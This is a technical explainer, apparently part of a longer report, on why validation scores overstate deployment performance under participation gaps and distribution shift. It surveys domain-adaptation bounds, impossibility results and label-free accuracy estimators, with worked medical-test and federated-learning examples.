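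By a lemma of Sun, Li and Wang, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an agent's model and the average is at most 2Lη/(1 − λ). With L = 1 and η = 0.01, this allows the agents' losses to differ from the averaged model's by about 16 points on the ring of 10, and by more than the largest possible loss on the ring of 100. For convex losses, the averaged model's loss is never higher than the average of the agents' losses, so its score tends to overstate how well their own models will perform. The agents could remove the difference by averaging their models for many more rounds after the last gradient step.

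### Averaging the validation scores

Agents can average their validation scores in the same way as their models. Richards and Rebeschini note that the algorithm reduces to plain averaging when the loss is zero, because it then takes no gradient steps. Suppose five agents on the ring of 10 measure an error rate of 6% on held-back records and the other five measure 10%. Each agent repeatedly replaces its score with the average of its own and its neighbours' scores. The mean stays at 8%, and the typical distance from it falls from 2 percentage points to at most 0.2 after 17 rounds. On the ring of 100, an agent's score after 17 rounds includes the scores of only 35 agents, so agents in different parts of the ring may still forecast different error rates.

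Eventually all the agents agree on the participants' mean score. They may take this agreement as confirmation, but it contains no information about unseen agents, because the participants exchange the same numbers whether unseen agents have an error rate of 8% or 30%. If the agents also average the squares of their scores, they can calculate how much participants differ, but not how much worse the model does on agents that did not train it.

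Unlike the information-based bounds described earlier, the stability bounds have no term for unseen agents. Richards and Rebeschini; Sun, Li and Wang; Zhu and colleagues; and Wang, Luo and colleagues all assume that every agent has the same data distribution, which rules out a participation gap. Le Bars and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, but they define expected risk as an average over the participating agents.

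The network could measure the participation gap if some agents passed models on without taking gradient steps. Such an agent would average its neighbours' models as usual and test the result on its own labelled records, which had no influence on training. The network would then average these agents' scores separately from the training agents' scores.

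## How distribution shift breaks the prediction

None of the bounds described so far limits the shift gap, which depends on how the cases change after training and on which mistakes the model makes.

### What each shift does to a fixed model

Covariate shift changes how often a model receives the inputs it tends to get wrong. Suppose a handwriting recogniser misreads 4% of upright letters and 20% of slanted ones. If slanted letters go from 10% to 60% of the input, its error rate rises from 5.6% to 13.6%, although it reads each style as well as before.

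Concept shift can turn right answers into wrong ones without any change in the inputs. Suppose a model sorts messages into "urgent" and "not urgent" with an error rate of 5%, and a new office uses the opposite label for a random 30% of messages. Then 30% of the right answers become wrong and 30% of the wrong ones become right, so the error rate rises to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 32%.

Label shift affects some measures of performance much more than others. Take a medical test with 95% sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A team validates it at a hospital where half of the patients are sick, then deploys it at a screening centre where 5% are. With 2,000 patients at each site, the results are:

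| | Hospital (50% sick) | Screening centre (5% sick) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with a positive result | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 200 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,900 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| Precision (share of positive results that are right) | 82.6% | 20.0% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 94.1% | 99.7% |

If a share π of patients is sick, accuracy is 0.95π + 0.80(1 − π), so it always lies between 80% and 95%. But precision approaches zero as the disease becomes rarer, because healthy patients then account for nearly all the positive results. A team that used the hospital's figures as its forecast would overestimate accuracy by almost 7 percentage points and precision by almost 63.

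At the screening centre, the test is less accurate than calling every patient healthy, which would be right 95% of the time. The test can still be useful for choosing whom to examine further, since a positive result raises the probability of disease from 5% to 20%.

### Site markers as shortcuts

Images often contain traces of where they were made, such as a scanner's typical noise or a stamp in the corner. These site markers contain no information about a patient's body, but they can predict the label. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for 90% of patients with pneumonia, many of whom are too ill to leave the ward, and for 10% of the others. A model that predicts pneumonia from the portable machine's stamp alone is right for 90% of the hospital's patients, including those held back for validation. At a hospital that chooses machines regardless of the diagnosis, and where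 half of the patients have pneumonia, the same model is right half the time.

Adding hospitals does not remove the shortcut if it still works on average. If eight hospitals use the portable machine in this way and two others of the same size choose a machine at random, predicting from the stamp alone is still 82% accurate.

Training on several sites can create a shortcut that no single site has. Suppose the hospital and the screening centre from the earlier example train a model together. They contribute equal numbers of patients and use slightly different scanners, and the signs of disease in an image are as informative as the medical test. A model that ignores the scanner has an accuracy of 87.5% at one site and 80.8% at the other, or 84.1% on average. A model that recognises the scanner can classify everyone at the screening centre as healthy, which raises the average to 91.3%. If another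 hospital, where half of the patients are sick, then buys the same scanner as the screening centre, the model will miss every case there because it classifies everyone scanned on that type of machine as healthy.

Keeping the data local does not prevent this, because the screening centre's updates lower the predicted probability of disease for images that look like its own, and averaging can preserve that effect. Validation makes the problem worse because the model with the shortcut scores higher on held-back patients from both sites, so a team that picks the best score will choose it. In the cases of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied, good and bad models tied in validation.

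### A bound on the error after a shift

The standard bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a model trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target:

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ*.

Let H be the set of models that training could return, such as all linear classifiers. The other symbols have these meanings:

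- d is the divergence between the input distributions. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs of models, is d/2.
- λ* is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

The proof for binary labels compares the trained model h with h*, the model that achieves λ*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus d/2, plus λ*, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

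In the earlier example, the error rate was 11% over the meta-distribution and 17% in deployment. If d/2 were 8 points and λ* were 4 points, the bound on deployment error would be 23%. If the source is instead the mixture of the participating agents' own distributions, d/2 + λ* limits the participation gap and the shift gap together, without assuming that the agents are a random sample.

The value of d depends on the set of classifiers considered. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows that the divergence between the same two distributions can be very different for two sets. Adding classifiers to a set adds pairs that might disagree, so d either grows or stays the same. It also adds candidates for h*, so λ* either shrinks or stays the same.

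### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

A team can estimate the divergence without labels from the target. It marks source inputs with 0 and an equal number of target inputs with 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of d/2 is 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 50%, the classifier cannot separate the two groups, and the estimate is zero. The estimate rises to 10 points at 45%, 50 points at 25%, and 100 points at 0%.

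This estimate tends to be too low to use in the bound. The trained classifier may not be the best one in H, and the bound uses disagreements between pairs of models, which can separate the two distributions better than single models can. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a valid bound requires an upper limit on d, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers.

The estimate was tested on Amazon reviews of five types of product, with clothing as the target. Linear models classified each review as positive or negative. Models trained on product types that the domain classifier could more easily separate from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance alone was well above 50 percentage points, so the bound on error was higher than the error rate of random guessing.

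Sampling error adds to the problem. The full theorem includes a term for the limited number m of unlabelled inputs from each distribution,

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of the variety of models in H, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The linear models had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 1%, the term is 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Getting it down to 5 points would take more than 400 million inputs from each.

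Neural networks have the same difficulty. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image tasks and found that all of them were vacuous, largely because of such sampling terms. Combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes analysis tightened them greatly.

### Why λ* needs labels from the target

Computing λ* requires knowing how often models are wrong on the target, and a team with enough labelled target data to find that out could measure its own model's error there directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues left λ* out of their calculations for product reviews because words such as "great" and "awful" mean much the same for any product, so one good classifier for all of them probably exists. That was a judgement about language, and a team with medical images would need a similar argument about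 its scanners and patients.

λ* can be high even when the measured divergence is low. Some methods train a network to represent inputs so that source and target look alike, which brings the estimated divergence close to zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on λ* for all such methods. For example, if images from the hospital and the screening centre look exactly alike to the classifier, it must call the same share q of patients sick at both sites. Its error rate at each site is then at least the difference between q and the share of patients who are actually sick, which is 50% at the hospital and 5% at the centre. The two error rates add up to at least 45 points whatever q is, so λ* is at least 45 points even though d is zero.

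### Several source agents

With several agents, the source can be a weighted mixture of their distributions. For a fixed model, the bound becomes the weighted average of its errors on the agents' distributions, plus half the divergence between the mixture and the target, plus λ* for the mixture and the target.

Suppose one agent has only daytime photographs and another has only night-time ones, while the deployment distribution is half of each. If models in H can separate day from night, d/2 is 50 points for either agent alone but zero for an equal mixture of their data. A bound that averaged the two agents' divergences would still include the 50-point term.

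Weighting can increase sampling error when agents hold unequal amounts of data. If the night-time agent has only 10% of the training records but gets half the weight, the sampling error is as large as if the team had 36% as many records. No weighting helps if the mixture and the target require different answers to the same inputs, because λ* then stays high.

Other measures of distance can be much stricter than d. Yang, Zhu and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the population's distribution and each agent's, which is infinite if an agent can never produce a kind of record that exists elsewhere, such as a photograph of a kangaroo. d counts a difference in inputs only if models in H make different predictions for those inputs.

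*Advocating for the Silent* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each loss by log(1/p), where p is the record's probability among participating agents, because records that are rare among them may be common elsewhere. This avoids measuring the distance to unseen agents. With natural logarithms, a record with p = 1% gets a weight of 4.6, and one with p = 50% gets 0.7. The paper's bound limits this weighted loss, so it gives errors on rare records more weight but does not predict the error rate at any particular place.

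### Two targets that no learner can tell apart

Better algorithms cannot avoid the last two terms of the bound. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however many records they collect.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with three decimals. Source inputs end in an odd digit, target inputs end in an even digit, and every source label is 0. The target labels are either all 1 or all 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it has no basis for returning different models. If its model gives label 1 to a share s of the target inputs, its error rate is 1 − s in the first case and s in the second. These add up to 1, so the model is wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

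Both targets satisfy covariate shift, because the source and target share no inputs, so one labelling rule can fit all the data. The divergence is also tiny if H contains only threshold models, which label inputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such models disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers. Only λ* differs between the two targets. It is zero when all labels are 0 and close to 100% when the target labels are 1, but the learner cannot tell which case it faces.

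Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that a small λ* is not enough when the divergence d is large. For each of two opposite targets, there may be a model that does well on both that target and the source. But the two models differ, and the learner cannot tell from the data which one to choose. If d and λ* are both small, the bound guarantees that ordinary training works. The covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition, and it is not needed when both hold.

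Reweighting is a popular remedy for distribution shift that gives source records more weight if similar inputs are common in the target. Suppose that source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and that all target inputs lie above 0.95. Ordinary training finds a threshold model that answers 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, which is wrong only for the 5% of source inputs above 0.95. Reweighting gives no weight to inputs below 0.95, so training returns a model that always answers 1.

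| Target labels | Target error after ordinary training | Target error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All 1, as in the source | 100% | 0% |
| All 0, the opposite of the source | 0% | 100% |

The unlabelled inputs are the same for both targets, so they do not reveal whether reweighting will help or harm.

### Restrictions that make a shift manageable

These are worst-case results, and nature does not choose labels to defeat a model. Methods can work if the shift is of a restricted kind, though the team usually needs outside knowledge to judge whether the restriction holds:

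- **Covariate shift with overlap.** The relation of label to input must stay the same, and every kind of target input must also occur in the source. In the handwriting example, each slanted letter would get a weight of 60/10 = 6 and each upright letter 40/90 = 0.44. When overlap holds, Breitholtz found that a bound based on such weights was the tightest that could be estimated. The opposite labels in the table violate the first condition, and the odd and even numbers violate the second. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that, in realistic data, the same input rarely occurs in both samples, so the samples can hardly ever contradict the assumption of a common labelling rule.
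- **Label shift.** The inputs typical of each label must be the same everywhere. A team could then adapt the hospital's data to the screening centre by giving sick patients a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and healthy ones 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, after estimating the new label frequencies from the model's predictions. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, extend this to many agents, which share their estimated ratios but no records. They report improvements of up to 20% in average test error on standard image collections. The restriction would fail if screening found milder cases with fainter signs, because the test would then detect fewer than 95% of them.
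- **A missing subgroup.** *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers a source in which one subgroup never appears. Under assumptions specific to this case, it bounds how much worse a reweighted classifier does on the target than the best available one. The bound grows with the error in the estimated parameters of the shift.

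### Tighter bounds for a single model

Much of the looseness of d comes from taking the worst case over all pairs of models, when a team wants to know about only one model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that model fixed and train a critic, a second model that should agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. Their bound, known as Dis², is

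target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling term.

Suppose the model's source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 20% of target inputs and 3% of source inputs. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and a 1% chance of failure, the sampling term is 4.8 points, compared with 970 points in the earlier calculation. The bound is then about 30%.

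The bound assumes that source and target share a labelling rule, and that the true labels produce no larger a difference in disagreement than the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg consider the second assumption plausible because the critic, unlike the true labels, was chosen to make the model fail. They acknowledge that no bound under shift is possible without assumptions.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed a conflict where source and target inputs overlap, because the critic must agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. This makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They use a domain classifier to reduce the reward for disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. Their tests covered ten image datasets and one language dataset. The table gives results for models whose training did not force source and target to look alike:

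| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Share of predictions that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dis², using internal features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Dis², using class scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, using internal features | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, using class scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% |
| Average thresholded confidence, a forecast without a guarantee | 6.6 points | 28.6% |

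ODD gives tighter bounds than Dis², but its bounds computed from class scores overstated accuracy in 6.6% of cases, when the chosen limit was 1%. The confidence-based forecast was closest on average but too optimistic in most cases. For models trained to make source and target data look alike, only about three-quarters of the bounds computed from class scores held, whether the method was Dis² or ODD. Mishra and Liu explain that such training can discard information needed on the target, and that the apparent overlap between source and target makes ODD's bound more lenient.

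Neither method can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. At the office that labels 30% of messages differently, a critic would disagree with the model roughly as often on target data as on source data, so the bound would stay near 5% plus the sampling term even though the true error rate was 32%.

### Whether a larger distance means a larger drop

Even if d is useless as a numerical limit, distances might still show which deployments will lose the most accuracy, though the evidence is mixed. *TabMF* (2026) describes a network that turns each dataset into a list of numbers. On nine tabular tasks, the distance between the source and target lists had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drop in accuracy. With only nine tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99, and rank correlation reflects only the order of the drops, not their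 size.

A distance computed on one feature can also miss a shift in another feature that lowers performance. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a traffic-signal controller under changing traffic. Fewer vehicles got through as the distribution over signal phases moved away from the one in training, even when the total number of vehicles stayed the same. But performance also dropped when the phase distribution stayed fixed and the number of vehicles rose or fell, a change that the phase distance does not measure.

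*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) examined image models fine-tuned on a new domain. It found that when only the domain changed, domain distances predicted relative performance better than other common measures did. The distances were less successful at predicting absolute performance, which is needed to forecast the error rate.

Distribution shift sometimes lowers the measured distance from the training data instead of raising it. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) measured how far skin-lesion images were from the typical training image, using the internal features of 13 saved versions of a model. In every version, images from a different collection had a lower median distance than test images from the original one. An alarm triggered by large distances would have ranked the new collection as more familiar than the original.

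A distance between distributions measures only the size of a shift, not whether it is harmful, harmless or helpful. If the share of sick patients moves from 50% to 5%, the medical test's accuracy falls to 80.8%; if it moves to 95%, accuracy rises to 94.3%, although the label frequencies change by the same amount. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, reports shifts in income and hospital-readmission data that did not harm predictions. It proposes estimating the change in accuracy directly, under additional assumptions, and using its original shift signal only to confirm that the data have changed.

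## Estimating deployment performance without labels

A team with unlabelled cases from a new site can try to estimate the model's error rate there directly, instead of measuring how far the inputs have shifted. It can use the model's predictions and confidence scores on those cases, along with labelled validation records from before the shift. Each method below substitutes an assumption for the missing labels. The impossibility results described earlier show that no assumption works for every shift, so a team needs to know how each assumption can fail.

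### Reweighting the validation records

Importance weighting estimates the deployment error rate from labelled validation records and unlabelled deployment inputs. It weights each validation record by how many times as common its kind of input is in deployment as in validation, then calculates the weighted share of mistakes. In the handwriting example, where slanted letters rise from 10% to 60% of the input, this gives the correct error rate of 13.6%.

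The estimate can be very noisy because it depends mostly on a few records with large weights. Only 50 of the 500 validation records are slanted, and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. Labelling 500 deployment records would give a standard error of 1.5 points. If only five validation records were slanted, each would have a weight of 60 and the standard error would be almost 11 points.

The team also has to estimate the weights, because photographs do not come sorted into two kinds. It can train a domain classifier on equal numbers of validation and deployment inputs. An input that the classifier assigns to deployment with probability p then gets the weight p/(1 − p). The weight is 49 at p = 98% and 99 at p = 99%, so a small error in p can double it. Overlap is usually the first assumption to fail. Some deployment inputs then never occur in the validation data, and no weight can make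 up for their absence.

Grouping the records by the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label, reduces the problem to a few weights. These invented figures will also serve for the next three methods:

| Confidence | Accuracy in validation | Share of validation records | Share of deployment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 70% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
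| 70% | 54% | 10% | 20% |

The model is right on 90% of the validation records. Weighting the accuracies in the second column by the deployment shares gives an estimated deployment accuracy of 83.8%. The estimate is correct if predictions with the same confidence are right equally often at both sites.

### Three estimates from confidence

The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence on the deployment inputs, so it needs no other data. In the example, the estimate is 92.0%. The method assumes that confidence equals the chance of being right, which is already false in validation, where mean confidence is 95.3% and accuracy is 90%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that modern neural networks are typically overconfident in this way.

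Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this with the labelled validation data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that amounts to

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence in validation − mean confidence in deployment).

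In the example, the estimated accuracy is 90 − (95.3 − 92.0) = 86.7%. The method assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount at both sites. If the model becomes more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, the estimate is too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count records instead of averaging their confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

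1. Measure the error rate on the validation records, here 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts 10% of the validation records below it. In the table, any value between 70% and 95% does this.
3. Count the deployment records below the threshold. Their share, here 20%, is the estimated error rate, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

The count treats every record below the threshold as a mistake and every record above it as correct. In validation this is wrong for 5.4% of records in each direction, so the errors cancel, but they may not cancel in deployment. If accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, 10.8% of deployment records are correct but below the threshold and 7.0% are mistakes above it, so the estimated accuracy is 3.8 points too low. The estimate fails more dangerously when a model makes new mistakes with high confidence, because these stay above the threshold and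 count as correct. A variant uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the highest probability, but has the same weakness.

From the same data, the four methods give estimates between 80% and 92%.

Unequal class sizes cause a further problem. A model might be 90% confident in every prediction but right for 95% of healthy patients and only 45% of sick ones. If 10% of the validation patients are sick, its accuracy is 90%, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. At a site where half the patients are sick, the estimate from average confidence is still 90%, but the true accuracy is 70%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore calibrate confidence separately for each class. In this example, calibrating by predicted class gives an estimate of 83%, which is better but still 13 points too high.

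### Agreement between models

When two models give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong, and detecting the disagreement requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this and builds on a regularity reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). Across many models and several image datasets, accuracy after a shift was close to a linear function of accuracy before it. The relation holds on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

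Finding the line that relates validation accuracy to deployment accuracy requires deployment labels. Baek and colleagues observed that where this line exists, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on validation and deployment inputs also follow a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be measured on unlabelled inputs, so their method fits the line to the agreement rates of several trained networks and uses it to convert each network's validation accuracy into an estimate of its deployment accuracy.

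For example, one pair of models agrees on 90% of validation inputs and 80% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87.5%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.25. A model with a validation accuracy of 92% should then have a deployment accuracy of about 83%. In practice, fitting the line would take far more than two pairs.

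The method fails when models make the same mistakes, because agreement then stays high while accuracy falls. Researchers have observed that the two lines match for neural networks, but have not proved that they must. Miller and colleagues had already found weaker relations for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. A line fitted across models of very different quality also gives little information about models that score the same in validation, such as the 50 copies of an image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

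### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues introduced black-box shift estimation in 2018 to estimate the new label frequencies under label shift from the model's own predictions. The method uses the model's error rates for each label, measured in validation, and the share of each predicted label in deployment.

The medical test described earlier has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If a share π of patients is sick, the share of positive results is

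0.95π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.20 + 0.75π.

If the model labels 23.75% of new cases positive, the estimated share that are actually positive is π = (0.2375 − 0.20)/0.75 = 5%. The estimated accuracy and precision are then 80.8% and 20%, as at the screening centre. With more than two labels, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix M, which lists how often the model predicts each label for each true label. The estimated frequencies of the true labels are M⁻¹q, where q lists the shares of the predicted labels.

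Dividing by 0.75 also magnifies noise. With 2,000 patients, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points for the share of positive results and 1.27 points for the estimated prevalence. A test with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity would require dividing by 0.10, which multiplies noise by ten.

The assumption that fails first is that the error rates for each label stay the same, which they do not if screening finds milder cases. If sensitivity falls to 57.5% and 10% of patients are sick, the share of positive results is 0.575 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 23.75%, exactly as before. The calculation again gives a prevalence of 5%, without any warning:

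| Per 2,000 patients | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 200 |
| Sick patients the test misses | 5 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 77.8% |

The accuracy estimate is only 3 points off, but the team expects five missed cases when there are 85. The method can reveal a violated assumption only when the estimate is impossible, such as the negative prevalence it would give if fewer than 20% of results were positive.

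Small changes in specificity also matter when a disease is rare. If the prevalence is 5%, a fall in specificity from 80% to 79% raises the estimated prevalence to 6.3%.

Wu, Choi and colleagues point out that black-box shift estimation approaches the true label frequencies as data accumulate, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. But it discards information by reducing each prediction to a single label. A maximum-likelihood alternative uses all the predicted probabilities and performs much better, especially after recalibration. Both methods assume that the inputs typical of each label stay the same.

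### What agents can do without pooling data

Most of these calculations need only summaries, which suits agents that keep their data local. A server can send each agent a confidence threshold, and the agent can return the number of its records that fall below it. The result is rough for an agent with 50 records: if about 20% of them fall below the threshold, chance alone gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Averaging the counts from many agents reduces this noise but does not correct any error in the method's assumption.

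*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) builds black-box shift estimation into a federated system. The server computes a confusion matrix from its pre-training data and sends it to the agents. Each agent combines the matrix with its own predictions to estimate its current label frequencies, then weights the loss measured earlier for each label by that label's estimated frequency. This gives the agent an estimate of its risk without new labels, and it uses the estimate to continue training.

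In simulations with 100 agents and gradually changing label frequencies, Fed-ADE reached an average accuracy of 73.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.8% for a version with a fixed step size. When the images gradually became more corrupted instead, the accuracies were 64.4% and 63.9%. Corruption changes how the images for each label look, so the assumption behind the risk estimate does not hold in that test. These accuracies measure how well the agents adapted, not how close the estimated risk was to the true risk.

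Other systems summarise the agents' data directly. In *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), each agent uses a shared network and a common projection to reduce each record to ten numbers. It then computes the mean and variance of each number, over all its records and separately for each label. With ten labels, this descriptor has 220 values, less than 1% of the model's parameter count. The server groups agents with similar descriptors and trains one model per group. A new agent without labels can compute only the 20 values that cover all its records, and it receives the model of the nearest group.

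On handwritten digits, unlabelled new agents averaged 94.0% accuracy with FLUX, compared with 85.6% for a single shared model. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.7% and 31.9%. A descriptor can therefore help a team choose a model. The team could also use it to forecast a new agent's accuracy from the accuracy in the nearest group, but this works only if similar inputs have similar labels.

Feroma, the successor to FLUX, repeats the matching in every training round to follow changes over time. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) tested Feroma's descriptors on 44,850 agent-round pairs from a handwritten-digit task. For each pair, it compared the distance between the two descriptors with the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The two distances differed by 0.49 on average and never by more than 1.1.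 Because 300 descriptors form exactly 44,850 pairs, the test may have covered far fewer than 44,850 separate datasets. It also used the full descriptors, which require labels. The test compared only distances, so it does not show that a descriptor predicts accuracy.

Noise added for privacy can disrupt the matching. With a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 10), Feroma's accuracy was almost the same as without noise. With a stronger guarantee (ε = 1), it fell from 85.8% to 57.8% when agents' inputs differed strongly.

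Both papers acknowledge that concept shift cannot be detected without labels. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues call detecting it from inputs alone a "known impossibility", and they give each new agent 20 labelled examples per class to choose a model under concept shift. These examples were not always enough to identify the right model. In the most severe setting on handwritten digits, where the data changed every round, accuracy was 79.7% with the labelled examples and 88.4% when the right model was known. On CIFAR-100, where 20 examples per class means 2,000 labels, the figures were 16.0% and 32.2%.

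### Why a drift alarm does not measure harm

A drift alarm compares recent data with a reference and goes off when the difference exceeds a limit. Fed-ADE makes two such comparisons and uses the results to set the size of its training steps. For the first, an agent averages the model's class probabilities over a batch of inputs and computes one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the previous batch's. The result is 0 if the two averages are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. The second compares the two batches' average internal features in a similar way.

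Like the distances between distributions described earlier, such a signal measures the size of a change and not its harm. The table shows this for the medical test, treating its share of positive results as the average prediction:

| Change in the share of sick patients | Change in positive results | Signal | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 5% | 57.5% to 23.8% | 0.19 | 87.5% to 80.8% |
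| 50% to 95% | 57.5% to 91.3% | 0.14 | 87.5% to 94.3% |

An alarm with a limit of 0.1 would go off in both cases, even though accuracy rises in the second. If 5% of patients are still sick in the next batch, accuracy stays at 80.8%, but the signal returns to 0 because it compares only successive batches. A slow change can also go undetected if each step stays below the limit. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference avoids both problems, but still doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen or risen.

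Park and colleagues prove that the sum of the prediction signals tracks the total change in label frequencies, within an error that depends on how well the model is calibrated. The guarantee is weakest when a shift has made the model overconfident, and it covers how much the label frequencies change, not how many mistakes the model makes.

Statistical significance also depends on sample size. With 100,000 cases in each batch, a rise in positive results from 23.75% to 24.25% is statistically significant, though it hardly affects accuracy. With 50 cases in each, even a change of 10 points could easily be due to chance. If 1,000 agents each run a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten alarms a day will be false. An alarm can still help a team decide where to collect labels first.

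### When higher validation accuracy means lower deployment accuracy

The linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain both wrong labels and nuisance features, which have no real connection to the label. A model can fit the wrong labels by relying on nuisance features. This may do little harm on familiar data but cause many mistakes when a shift changes those features. The paper proves a lower limit on a linear classifier's error after a shift and demonstrates the reversal on artificial and real data. More training data did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

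Shortcuts can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the model that recognises the scanner does better in validation than the one that ignores it. At another hospital with the screening centre's scanner, where half the patients are sick, the model that recognises the scanner is right 50% of the time and the other model 87.5%.

The estimators do not detect this failure. If the shortcut model's confidence matches the frequencies at the screening centre, the model is 80% sure that a patient with signs of disease is healthy and 99.7% sure of its predictions for other patients. At the new hospital, its average confidence is 88%, but its accuracy is 50%. Two such models would also agree on every patient there. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong.

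### How large the errors are in practice

Li, Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this dependence on the model's own outputs by adding a second model. Their method, FRAP, uses labelled validation data, deployment inputs and a general image model trained on a wide range of pictures. It rescales the general model's confidence to match the deployed model's and combines the two models' predictions. It then counts the inputs on which the deployed model's predictions fit the combination worse than a threshold set on validation data, as in average thresholded confidence. The method is likely to fail first on specialised images poorly covered by the general model's training data.

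They compared it with existing estimators on 18 image test sets, including corrupted photographs and satellite images. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true error rates for the three best results they highlight:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| FRAP with the general model CLIP | 6.53 points |
| COTT, which compares the predictions with the label frequencies in validation | 6.72 points |
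| FRAP with the general model SigLIP | 7.32 points |

FRAP with CLIP was the most accurate on only six of the 18 test sets, so no single method is clearly the best choice for a new site. The average error of FRAP with CLIP is close to the 6.6 points that Mishra and Liu measured for average thresholded confidence. An error of this size is large compared with the difference between predicted and realised error rates that a team wants to estimate, which was 9 points in the example at the start.

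Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested their calibration by class on six tasks, including some with medical images, across 6,572 test settings. They report estimation errors 43% smaller than earlier methods in real-world classification, and more than 50% smaller in segmentation, where a model marks regions of an image. Their tests focused on changes in how images are acquired, such as different scanners.

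Other estimators use dispersity, which measures how evenly predictions are spread across the classes. A model that suddenly gives nearly every input the same label has often failed. But an accurate model would also do this at a screening centre where 95% of patients are healthy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) found that dispersity-based measures can be less reliable when some classes are much more common than others.

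### How many labels would settle the question

Labelling a random sample of deployment cases requires no assumption about the kind of shift. For a true error rate of 17%, as in the example at the start, these numbers of independent cases give the following 95% margins of error:

| Labelled cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 54 | 10 points |
| 217 | 5 points |
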